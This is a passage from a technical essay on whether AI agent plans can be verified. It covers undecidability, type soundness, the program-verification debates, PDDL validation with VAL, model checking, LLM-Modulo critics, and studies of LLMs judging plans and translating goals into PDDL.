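3. On a day when some customer needs a reminder, the new plan reaches the goal exactly when Q finishes.
4. An algorithm that judged every such plan correctly would therefore decide, for any program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

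This argument applies only if plans can contain unrestricted loops. If a plan is a finite sequence of actions, and a finite domain model describes when each action is possible and what it changes, a checker can simulate the plan. It starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, tests whether the action is possible and applies its changes. Then it tests whether the goal holds. The original invoice plan would need five such updates. Limits on the number of rounds, like LangGraph's, also keep a workflow from looping forever, though a single step might still run a script that never ends.

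Rice's theorem also allows useful checks. It rules out a check that is right about every program, but a sound check can still accept many correct plans if it is allowed to reject some other correct ones. When the intention is missing, however, a check can be sound only by rejecting every plan, so for most agent plans this is a bigger problem than undecidability.

### What structure can show

Structural checks can still refute a plan. If "send" is the only step that contacts customers and no path leads to it, no run sends a reminder, whatever the models return. We can reject this plan knowing only that the owner sometimes wants a reminder sent, even though sending nothing is correct on a day when nobody is overdue. One missing necessary condition is enough to refute a plan, but to prove that it works we would have to show that every condition holds, including those outside the plan.

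A structural check can also prove that a plan meets a goal that is itself about structure. If the owner wants every route to "send" to pass through an approval step, checking the graph is enough to show whether the plan meets that goal, as in Agentproof's stricter human-gate check. The check doesn't show whether the person approving reads the reminders.

NormCode isolates each step, which allows a similar proof about data. An owner who wants to keep customers' bank details away from the drafting model could give it only an excerpt of each customer's record. The plan's connections show that the drafting step doesn't receive the full record, as long as the orchestrator enforces the isolation. They don't show whether the excerpt leaves out the bank details, because that depends on what the excerpt contains.

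The best-known guarantee of this kind is the proof in Milner's *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978) that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". The phrase has a narrow meaning. In Milner's small example language, "wrong" is a special value that represents a failure during the run. A program produces it only by testing a condition that is neither true nor false or by trying to apply something that isn't a function.

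In the proof, both values and expressions have types, but "wrong" has none. The proof shows, for each way of building an expression, that a well-typed expression always evaluates to a value of its type, so the result can't be "wrong". A sound check is possible here because the language itself defines what counts as going wrong, regardless of what any user intends.

Well-typed programs can still do the wrong thing. One of Milner's examples is a function called map, which applies another function to every item in a list. By its type, map takes a function from A to B and a list of As, and returns a list of Bs. A function that ignores both inputs and returns an empty list also fits this type. A program that never finishes can also pass the type check, because in Milner's theory an endless computation has every type.

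The type checker also rejects some harmless programs, a compromise that Rice's theorem permits. Milner describes a function that applies the same operation to two inputs. It could safely reverse a list of numbers and a list of words, but the type system rejects this use because it requires both inputs to have the same type.

Milner reports that the type checker for the language ML, after nearly two years of use, trapped "a significant proportion of programming errors". Passing it is therefore evidence, though not proof, that a program works. Passing a structural check is similar evidence about a plan. That evidence is strong if the planner's mistakes usually damage the plan's form, but weak if the planner almost always writes well-formed plans and sometimes misreads requests. PlanCompiler's planner was closer to the second case.

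### Could a type state the whole goal?

The strongest objection to the argument so far is that types can be more precise than this. Types in some programming languages, such as Lean, can express almost any mathematical statement. In such a language, the filter step's output could have the type "exactly those unpaid invoices whose due date was more than 30 days ago". The faulty twin would then fail the type check, because its condition doesn't produce such a list.

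The objection is correct, and it shows that the limit isn't in type checking itself. But the type contains a formal goal, which the original plan did not. The checker also needs assumptions about each step, for example that the loading step returns all the unpaid invoices and that the due-date field holds the actual due date. It proves only that the plan reaches the formal goal if those assumptions hold. Somebody still has to establish that the formal goal matches the intention, and that the assumptions are true of the firm's records, the models and the tools.

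If the planner that misread the request also writes the type, both the plan and the type will refer to the issue date, and the faulty plan will pass. The central result still applies to a plan that includes its goal, because a check of the plan and the written goal together doesn't have the owner's intention as an input. The check can be sound for the written goal but unsound for the intended one.

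The assumptions are hardest to support for steps that use language models. A type could declare that the drafting step produces "a polite reminder with the correct amount", but the declaration doesn't ensure that the model's output fits that description. Guan and colleagues suggest adding specialised types to NormCode, such as one for patient records, and rules such as one that every medical diagnosis must cite evidence. A checker could confirm that a diagnosis includes a citation, but deciding whether the cited evidence supports the diagnosis requires medical judgment.

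### The debate about program verification

Computer scientists have argued over these points for decades in debates about program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. According to John McCarthy's notes *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, Turing in 1948.

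In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued against formal program verification as a whole. They argued mainly that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it in other work, and that nobody would do this for a program's verification. In their example, the verification of a 300-line program ran to 20,000 lines. They also predicted that an automatic verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real program.

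Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). A later comment on the letter credits the paper with excellent observations, but objects that it contrasted a reasonable engineering approach that ignores verification with a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held.

The prediction was wrong. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes seL4, the core of an operating system, as verified in all its functions. A program can check a long proof that no person would want to read, which weakens the social argument considerably.

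A shorter argument in the 1979 paper has lasted better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". De Millo and colleagues considered this self-evident and said they would not object to verification because of it. Experience with seL4 supports their argument, since its developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that its programming interface is what they intended.

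De Millo and colleagues also argued that proving a program consistent with its specification has value only if people derive the two independently. In practice, they wrote, developers change the program in light of the specification and the specification in light of the program's failures. "Only" seems too strong, since trying to write a proof can expose mistakes in either one. But the need for independence explains why a planner that writes both the plan and its types has so little protection against its own misreading.

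Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses an example to show that a program can meet its specification without doing what the programmer wanted. A programmer wants to split a number C into two factors, and specifies that the program must return A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer then adds that neither A nor B may be 1, but a new version could still meet the specification by returning −1 and −14. Smith concludes that such proofs establish only "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions, and that computer scientists should stop calling this correctness.

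Smith was also concerned about whether a program's model of the world matches the world itself. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The designers had not allowed for this, so a specification based on their picture of the world would probably have left out the moon too, and a proof against that specification would not have revealed the problem. Smith drew a diagram with a model of the world between the program and the world. Proofs cover the link between the program and the model, but Smith wrote that there was no theory of the link between the model and the world.

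The philosopher James Fetzer made a broader claim in 1988. *Program verification* argues that deduction can verify algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not programs, because they are causal models of those structures. A completely reliable and generally applicable way to guarantee a program's performance is therefore "not even a theoretical possibility". Some of the later confusion came from the word "program". In *Program and Code*, Hähnle proposed using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what produces signals in a device, which makes Fetzer's claim one about code.

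In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that it attacked a straw man, since verification researchers didn't claim to guarantee what physical hardware would do, and that the same reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that physical systems allow only relative verification, which isn't conclusive the way absolute verification is. The two sides were fairly close on the central point, since Fetzer held that an absolute guarantee was impossible and the signatories denied that anyone was offering one.

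Fetzer's target was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, and part of the dispute was about a quotation. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) quoted Hoare as writing that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". With those words, the consequences depend on both the program and its surroundings, much as the outcome of a plan depends on p, w and m. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and that proof is possible only for the model.

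Barwise thought Fetzer was right about the limits but too pessimistic about their importance, since all applied mathematics relies on models that might not fit reality. A proof that a program carries out an algorithm is usually a good sign that the real machine will do so too, because engineers understand computers well. Barwise worried more about whether the algorithm is right for the task and whether the designers anticipated how people would use the system. Users are much harder to model than computers. His reassurance about machines doesn't extend to an agent plan that calls a language model, because nobody can predict the model's output as reliably as a processor's behaviour.

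Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that verification is impossible. Every program satisfies a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. This exception is consistent with the central result, which requires two incompatible intentions. If users would accept any outcome, a structural check could soundly accept every plan, but those users would have little reason to plan.

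Paulson considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. In another post, *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (2025), he rejects the common belief that verification yields no knowledge until it is complete. Structural checks on plans can likewise rule out particular faults without showing whether the plan works.

Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, was one of the ten people who signed the letter against Fetzer. In a later column, which the blogger egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

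## Can a plan be proved to reach a formally stated goal?

For many plans, a program can quickly prove that the plan reaches a formal goal, meaning one written in a language that a program can test. The program needs the goal, a starting state and a domain model, which describes the available actions. A plan is valid if, according to the domain model, it leads from the starting state to the goal. Such a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree, which is less than users want.

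### Validating a plan by hand

Most planning research uses some version of STRIPS, a formalism from 1971. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, define it in terms of sets. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set is false. Each action a has a set of preconditions, pre(a), a set of facts that it adds, add(a), and a set that it deletes, del(a). The action is possible in state S if every fact in pre(a) is in S. It then produces the state

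(S \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is S without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

Here is the invoice plan cut down to three actions and one customer, Acme:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | accounting system online | invoices loaded | nothing |
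| Draft | invoices loaded; Acme overdue | draft ready | nothing |
| Send | draft ready; mail server up | Acme reminded | draft ready |

The starting state has three facts: "accounting system online", "mail server up" and "Acme overdue". The goal is "Acme reminded".

1. "Load" is possible because the accounting system is online. It adds "invoices loaded".
2. "Draft" is possible because the invoices are loaded and Acme is overdue. It adds "draft ready".
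3. "Send" is possible because the draft is ready and the mail server is up. It adds "Acme reminded" and deletes "draft ready".

The final state contains "Acme reminded", so the plan is valid.

This test catches mistakes that structural checks miss. Suppose the plan ends with "send" twice. Every reference resolves, because an earlier step defined the draft. But the first "send" deletes "draft ready", so the second is impossible and the plan is invalid. The test's result also depends on the starting state, unlike a structural check's. If the starting state doesn't include "Acme overdue", "draft" is impossible and the same three steps are invalid.

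### How an omission makes a bad plan valid

Suppose the author of the domain model forgets to include "invoices loaded" in the preconditions of "draft". The two-step plan "draft, send" is then valid. In the real firm, the language model would write to Acme without any invoice data, and would either leave out the amount or invent one. A planning program that looks for the shortest plan would choose this plan over the one that loads the invoices first.

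A missing precondition is hard to notice because removing one never makes a valid plan invalid. Every action that was possible before is still possible and has the same effects. Testing the model on correct plans therefore can't expose the omission, so someone has to test it on plans that ought to fail.

The starting state can also contain mistakes that the proof doesn't catch. Suppose a script decides whether to include "Acme overdue" by counting days from the issue date, the same error as in the faulty twin. The proof then succeeds for a customer who shouldn't get a reminder.

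### PDDL and VAL

Researchers usually write these models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file describes the kinds of facts and actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The drafting action might look like this, with ?c standing for any customer:

```
(:action draft
  :parameters (?c)
  :precondition (and (invoices-loaded) (overdue ?c))
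  :effect (draft-ready ?c))
```

The best-known validator for PDDL is VAL. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, Howey and Long (2003) explain that VAL became possible once the organisers of a planning competition had precisely defined the language's meaning, creating a consensus on what counts as a valid plan. Fox and Long (2003) added time and resources to the language in version 2.1, which they describe in *PDDL2.1*.

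A validator for the basic language is a short program. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes one whose only structural check is parsing the actions. The validator then tests each action's preconditions against the current state and tests whether the goal holds in the final state.

A validator such as VAL, a C++ program, can have bugs. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a different validator follows the formal definition of a valid plan. This removes one source of error, but a verified validator would still accept "draft, send" if the precondition were missing.

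### Model checking

VAL follows one plan from one starting state, whereas model checking can cover many possible runs. It represents the plan as a state-transition system, which consists of states, permitted starting states and permitted moves between states. It represents the goal as a formula in a temporal logic, which can express claims about a whole run. In linear temporal logic (LTL), F p means that p is true at some point and G p means that p is always true. The invoice goal would be F(Acme reminded), and an owner could add G(not Birch reminded) to require that Birch, a customer who owes nothing, is never reminded.

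The checker then looks for a counterexample, a permitted run that breaks the formula. One technique, bounded model checking, turns the search for a counterexample with k moves into a single logical formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Goal(s₀, …, sₖ)

The formula is true when s₀ is a permitted starting state, every move is permitted, and the run violates the goal. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a failing run step by step. If no such values exist, no run of that length fails.

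Suppose nobody knows whether the mail server will be up. A model checker can allow both possibilities as starting states. It would then report a run in which loading and drafting succeed but sending fails because the server is down.

### The J.P. Morgan study

Few users can write a transition system, so one option is to have a language model write it. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), of J.P. Morgan's AI research group, tested this in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. They took plans in ordinary language from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems, along with descriptions of each problem's setting and goal. Given one worked example, GPT-5 and GPT-4o translated each plan into a transition system and an LTL formula for the model checker NuSMV.

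In the translation, each fact becomes a true-or-false variable and each action becomes an update that happens only if its preconditions hold. A variable called "stage" makes the actions run in order, and the goal is written as F(goal). NuSMV then classifies the plan as valid or invalid. If it can't parse the translation, the plan counts as undecided. For comparison, the researchers also asked both models directly whether each plan was valid.

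| Method | Undecided | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that are really valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepts.

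The accuracy figures leave out the undecided plans. Ramani and colleagues defend this as the clearest way to show performance on the plans that NuSMV judged, and they report the undecided share separately. But a user needs a verdict on every plan. GPT-5's translations led to correct verdicts on about 89% of all plans (95.89% of the 93.13% that were decided). Even if every undecided plan were counted as correctly judged, the total would be about 96%, still below the 99.59% for direct judgement. Direct judgement also took about a third as long. GPT-5's reasoning effort was set to "low" for these results.

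The precision and recall figures imply that, with GPT-5's translations, over 90% of the wrong verdicts were rejections of valid plans. Rejecting a valid plan is safer than accepting an invalid one if a person then reviews the rejected plans.

A correct verdict doesn't show that the translation was correct. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The accuracy score only compares verdicts with the benchmark's labels, so an inaccurate formal model that gives the correct verdict counts as a success. The share of plans with a faithful proof must be lower than 89%, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

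As the paper describes it, the encoding also differs from plan validity. F(goal) only requires the goal to be true at some point, but a valid plan must make it true at the end. Also, an update whose preconditions fail does nothing. The plan that sends twice would therefore pass, since the first "send" reaches the goal and the second changes nothing. The high precision suggests that such cases were rare in the benchmark, or that GPT-5 wrote stricter models than the description implies.

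### What does a proof add when direct judgement scores higher?

These results favour asking GPT-5 for a quick verdict on a short plan in a clearly described setting. They are weaker evidence about formal verification in general, because the language model had to translate every plan into a new formal model, and the study mostly measures how well it did that. PlanBench takes its problems from formal planning domains, so a validator such as VAL could have checked the original plans against the original domain files without any translation.

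A firm that runs the invoice plan every week could describe "load", "draft" and "send" once, have someone review the description and reuse it for every plan. A mistake in it would affect many plans, but the firm would only have to find and fix it once. A direct judge assesses each plan afresh, so correcting one verdict does not improve the next.

PlanBench is also an unfavourable test for model checking because its plans are fixed sequences that start from a known state, so each has only one run to examine. If ten facts about the starting state were unknown, there would be up to 1,024 starting states. A model checker would cover them all, while a language model would have to reason about them together without missing any from which the plan fails.

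When a check fails, the counterexample is useful because anyone can replay it against the model and see which step went wrong. A proof that the plan succeeds offers only limited reassurance, because it rules out mistakes in the reasoning but not in the formal model.

### The LLM-Modulo position

A division of labour follows naturally from this, and planning researchers proposed it before GPT-5 existed. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that LLMs can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but are good at suggesting candidates for other programs to check. In their LLM-Modulo framework:

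1. The LLM proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics, such as VAL, simulators or unit tests, judge correctness. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and these can be LLMs.
3. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the LLM tries again.
4. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

Any plan the system outputs is as trustworthy as its hard critics, however bad the LLM is at planning. The LLM's ability determines only whether the system outputs a plan. People help write the domain model once per domain and clarify the goal once per problem, but they don't guide the LLM through its attempts. The authors worried that someone who knows the answer would end up steering the LLM towards it.

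The evidence at the time supported their low opinion of LLM planning. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be executed and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, a toy domain about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 problems without being shown an example. It solved only one when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that doesn't affect an ordinary planning program. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, concluded that LLMs were doing "approximate retrieval", reassembling plans from their training data. With feedback from VAL, LLM performance in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds, but only to about 10% on the disguised version.

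### The case against self-verification

An alternative is to have the LLM check its own plans. Supporters of this approach often argued that checking a solution is easier than finding one, which is true of many problems in computer science. Kambhampati replied that this is irrelevant if the LLM retrieves its verdicts the same way it retrieves its plans.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 instances of each of four problems: the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), colouring a graph so that neighbours differ, Blocksworld, and Blocksworld with disguised names.

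| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as its own critic | Sound verifier that reports the first error | Sound verifier, 25 attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-criticism made results worse in three of the four problems. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct solutions it saw, so the system replaced good answers with bad ones. A sound verifier improved results in all four problems, and in three of them, 25 attempts without feedback did better than up to 15 attempts with feedback. Most of the benefit seems to come from making many guesses and reliably recognising a good one.

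Self-criticism did help in Blocksworld, but the critic was unreliable. In a separate test of 500 Blocksworld plans, 155 were correct. GPT-4 accepted 131 of these and 64 of the 345 incorrect ones. Of the plans it accepted, 67% (131 of 195) were correct, compared with 31% of all the plans. Its approval was therefore evidence that a plan was correct, but a third of the plans it approved were wrong.

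Repeated attempts make this worse on hard problems. Suppose the planner cannot solve a problem and the critic accepts 18.6% of bad plans, as GPT-4 did here. If the critic's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one bad plan in 15 rounds is 1 − 0.814¹⁵, or about 95%. The errors are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower. A sound verifier would reject all 15 plans, so the user would at least learn that the system had failed.

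### What newer models can do

Some LLMs can now plan, contrary to earlier claims. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested LLMs on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each LLM had one attempt per problem and no tools. A later version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245 problems. Scorpion Maidu, which won the track for finding any valid plan at the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

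Disguising the names lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only to 231. The model recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so similar problems in its training data may have helped. In the other four domains, it solved only seven fewer problems in total, a result that approximate retrieval poorly explains.

The same paper shows why a verifier is still useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems and did much worse than the planners in some domains. In a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while a standard planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed, because an LLM's plans are not guaranteed to be valid.

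LLMs have also become better at judging plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to Blocksworld with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Self-criticism raised its success rate from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with feedback from a validator. The critic's prompt contained the domain model and instructions to go through the plan action by action, test the preconditions and write down the next state. The final verdict was a majority vote over five critiques.

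On a harder set of Blocksworld problems, self-criticism with a single critique and no worked examples raised success from about 56% to 79.5% when the prompt included an instruction to verify each action, but only to 57.5% without it. So the critic worked well when it imitated VAL, though it was still less reliable than VAL. On a set with three to seven blocks, a validator's feedback led to 92.7% success and self-criticism to 79.5%, and the critic's most common error was accepting a wrong plan.

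Sarrof and colleagues give a theoretical reason why writing down the states might matter. They prove that transformers, the type of neural network behind most LLMs, can learn from short plans to verify much longer ones in domains where every effect of an action changes the state. In those domains, a model can tell whether a fact is true by counting how often the plan has added and deleted it. In STRIPS generally, counting can fail. The plan "load, draft, draft, send, send" adds "draft ready" twice before the first "send" deletes it, so a model that counts would conclude that one draft is left for the second "send". But a STRIPS state is a set, which holds each fact only once, so the first "send" removed "draft ready" entirely. For some domains where counting fails, the theory predicts that transformers won't learn to verify long plans. The prediction doesn't obviously apply to a model that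 writes out every state.

All these results come from settings with a complete domain model. Most agent plans have no such model, and LLM judges do less well without one. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators on 720 samples. Gemini 3 Pro's judgments matched the annotators' 92.2% of the time with a reference answer and 80.8% without one. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), which covers plans for household tasks, nearly everything DeepSeek-R1 flagged was a real error, but it missed about a third of the errors in human-written plans.

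Without a formal goal, it may be unclear what counts as success. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that a trip-planning benchmark from Google counted a travel day as time spent in both cities. GPT-5 lost marks for counting it only toward the city of departure, which is at least as reasonable. The paper calls judging plans with an LLM difficult and "potentially, ill-posed".

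### What is left of the LLM-Modulo position?

The claims that LLMs cannot plan and cannot check plans are out of date. Frontier models can solve hard planning problems, and they can check plans well when given a domain model and room to reason. The recommendation to let an external verifier make the final decision still holds, because it never depended on LLMs being bad at planning. Even if the planner is right 99% of the time, a sound verifier will reject the invalid plans that remain, and running it takes very little compute compared with an LLM call.

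Later work extends this arrangement. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's results as a reward for training a planning model, as well as to filter the model's output. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which an LLM writes a program and a trusted external verifier guarantees that it is correct. Proving that a program solves every problem in a domain is much more useful than proving that one plan reaches its goal.

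The position is weakest where no hard critic exists. For example, VAL can't check a request to send polite reminders until someone has formalised it. Kambhampati and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. In their travel-planning experiments, LLMs successfully wrote code for critics that enforced constraints such as the budget, and the framework performed about six times as well as the baselines. But the guarantee then depends on code that an LLM wrote. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, likewise concludes that the bottleneck is specification, or translating what people want into formal terms.

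### Critics that compare the plan with the request

Many systems do without a formal goal and ask a language model whether the plan fulfills the request. *AgenticData* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-analysis system with an unusually detailed set of such checks. The system turns a question in ordinary language into a tree of operations, and several error detectors examine the tree before it runs.

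Some of the detectors are structural. One works out which columns each operation would produce, without processing any data, and checks that later operations use only columns that exist. Others compare the plan with the question. The logic detector gives an LLM the task, the plan and descriptions of the operations, and prompts it to list mismatches. If the question is about the ten largest customers and the plan never sorts them, the LLM should report the missing step. Another detector handles questions that the system has split into parts. It uses an LLM to reconstruct the original question from the parts alone, then compares the two versions. If the question was about total fees and no part mentions payments, the comparison should reveal the omission.

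The planner revises a plan when an LLM-based validator flags a problem, and a plan counts as "accepted" once all the validators have passed it. The system also stores the plans that led towards acceptance and uses them to guide later ones. A validator's mistakes can therefore spread, because a bad plan it approves becomes an example for later plans.

Unlike a structural check, these LLM critics read the request as well as the plan, so they have a good chance of detecting that "overdue" became "issued" in the faulty invoice plan.

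The critics' approval is still only evidence, and its strength depends on how often the planner is wrong and how many bad plans the critics let through. Sun and colleagues report 91% accuracy on over 200 questions at a Chinese power-grid company and 92% on 300 tasks at a bank, well above simpler agents. If the system ran only accepted plans, in 8–9% of cases the critics approved a wrong plan or something went wrong afterwards. Distinguishing these two causes would require testing the critics on plans with known errors, because the accuracy figures combine them.

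*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* found that LLM judges generally did best when the same model was also the planner. That may hold for catching slips, such as a missing step, but it is less likely to hold for catching misreadings. If the planner takes "overdue" to mean "old", a judge based on the same model may well agree.

If the two owners who mean different things by "overdue" type the same sentence, even a system that interpreted requests perfectly couldn't tell which meaning each intended. But it could detect the ambiguity and ask, which a validator like VAL never does.

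## How can one know that the formal goal is the intended one?

VAL takes the formal goal as given, so a proof that a plan is valid is only as useful as that goal. When a language model has written the goal from a user's request, someone still has to check whether the goal matches what the user wants.

### A solvable problem with the wrong goal

Suppose that two customers, Acme and Corbin, are overdue, and the owner asks for a reminder to every overdue customer. A language model turns the request into this PDDL problem:

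```
(define (problem reminders)
  (:domain invoices)
  (:objects acme corbin)
  (:init (accounting-online) (mail-up)
         (overdue acme) (overdue corbin))
  (:goal (reminded acme)))
```

The file parses, and a planner finds a plan that loads the invoices, drafts a reminder for Acme and sends it. VAL accepts the plan. But Corbin never gets a reminder, because the model left "(reminded corbin)" out of the goal.

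Testing whether the problem is solvable can't reveal that a condition is missing from the goal, because every plan that reaches the full goal also reaches the shorter one. Dropping a condition can also make an unsolvable problem solvable, which is a risk for systems that keep revising a problem until a planner can solve it. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) lists weakened goals, missing constraints and altered object types among the ways a model can produce a solvable problem that no longer matches the task.

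### Planetarium: when are two planning problems the same?

One way to find such mistakes is to compare the model's problem with a correct version, called a reference. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 descriptions, each with a reference problem. Comparing the files as text would not work, because different files can describe the same problem. For example, a model might call the customers "c1" and "c2", or add "(invoices-loaded)" to the goal. The addition changes nothing, because a reminder can only go out after the invoices are loaded, and no action unloads them.

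The benchmark's test handles both kinds of difference:

1. Complete each goal by adding every fact that is true in all the goal states a plan could reach. For the invoice problem, this adds "(invoices-loaded)" to any goal that lacks it.
2. Turn each problem into a graph. Every object and every fact becomes a node, and edges connect each fact to the objects it mentions. Labels show the type of fact and whether it belongs to the starting state or the goal.
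3. Look for an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one pairing of the nodes in the two graphs that preserves all edges and labels. If one exists, the problems are equivalent.

The faulty invoice problem fails the third step because its goal has one "reminded" node and the correct goal has two, so no pairing exists. The graph includes the starting state as well as the goal because otherwise a problem about reminding a customer who owes money would match one about reminding a customer who doesn't.

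Zuo and colleagues prove that their test gives the right answer when both problems use the same domain file. However, the first step needs rules written by hand for each domain, and they wrote these only for stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated the descriptions, 96.1% of its problems parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were judged correct. Many of the errors came from adding object types to domains that don't use them, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored these additions. Adding a type makes the file wrong, but it doesn't mean the model misunderstood the goal.

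Other models of that period did little better. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 Planetarium problems, and the best reached about 32%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of problems that parsed but was among the worst at producing equivalent ones.

### Accepting a problem without a reference

Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference, since a user who had one wouldn't need a translation. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, therefore separate the checks that a working system could run from the comparison with a reference, which they make only afterwards. In their system, a model receives a description and a correct domain file and writes the problem file. The system accepts the problem only if it passes five tests:

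1. The file parses.
2. It fits the domain, so that every object is declared and every fact has a known name and suitable arguments.
3. A planner finds a plan.
4. VAL confirms that the plan is valid.
5. An LLM critic judges the problem faithful to the description.

If a test fails, the model gets its draft back with a list of the faults and an instruction to make the smallest edits that fix them. The loop stops when the problem passes, when the model returns the same draft again, when the feedback contains nothing to act on, or after three attempts.

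Rosa and colleagues then compared the final files with the references. A file matches its reference structurally if both have the same objects, starting facts, goal facts and quantity to minimise or maximise, ignoring the objects' names. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini was both the writer and the critic. An appendix gives results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The table shows the runs in which the prompt included one worked example. Each pair gives the share of problems accepted, then the share that matched the reference, out of about 60 problems.

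| Problems | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58.3% / 41.7% | 98.3% / 91.4% | 100% / 96.7% |
| AutoPlanBench, domains shared with Planetarium | 75.0% / 71.4% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| AutoPlanBench, other domains | 48.3% / 65.0% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 66.7% |
| Problems with time and numbers | 73.3% / 6.7% | 96.7% / 13.3% | 100% / 21.7% |

On Planetarium, about a third of the GPT-4.1-mini problems that the system accepted did not match the reference. On problems involving time and numbers, about nine in ten did not match. The stronger models passed nearly every acceptance test, but most of their problems involving time and numbers did not match either.

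In the third row, GPT-4.1-mini has the opposite result, with more matches than acceptances. The system rejected 18.3% of problems even though they matched the reference. Repair also lowered the share of matches from 71.7% for the first drafts to 65.0% at the end, while acceptance stayed at 48.3%.

### Does a mismatch show that the problem is wrong?

Rosa and colleagues stress that a structural mismatch with the reference doesn't make an encoding wrong, because the same task can have several correct encodings. Without a worked example, only 76.7% of Opus 4.7's Planetarium problems matched the reference structurally, but all of the model's problems passed Planetarium's equivalence test, so every mismatch was a false alarm. In the same setting, 81.4% of GPT-5.5's problems matched structurally and 93.2% passed the equivalence test.

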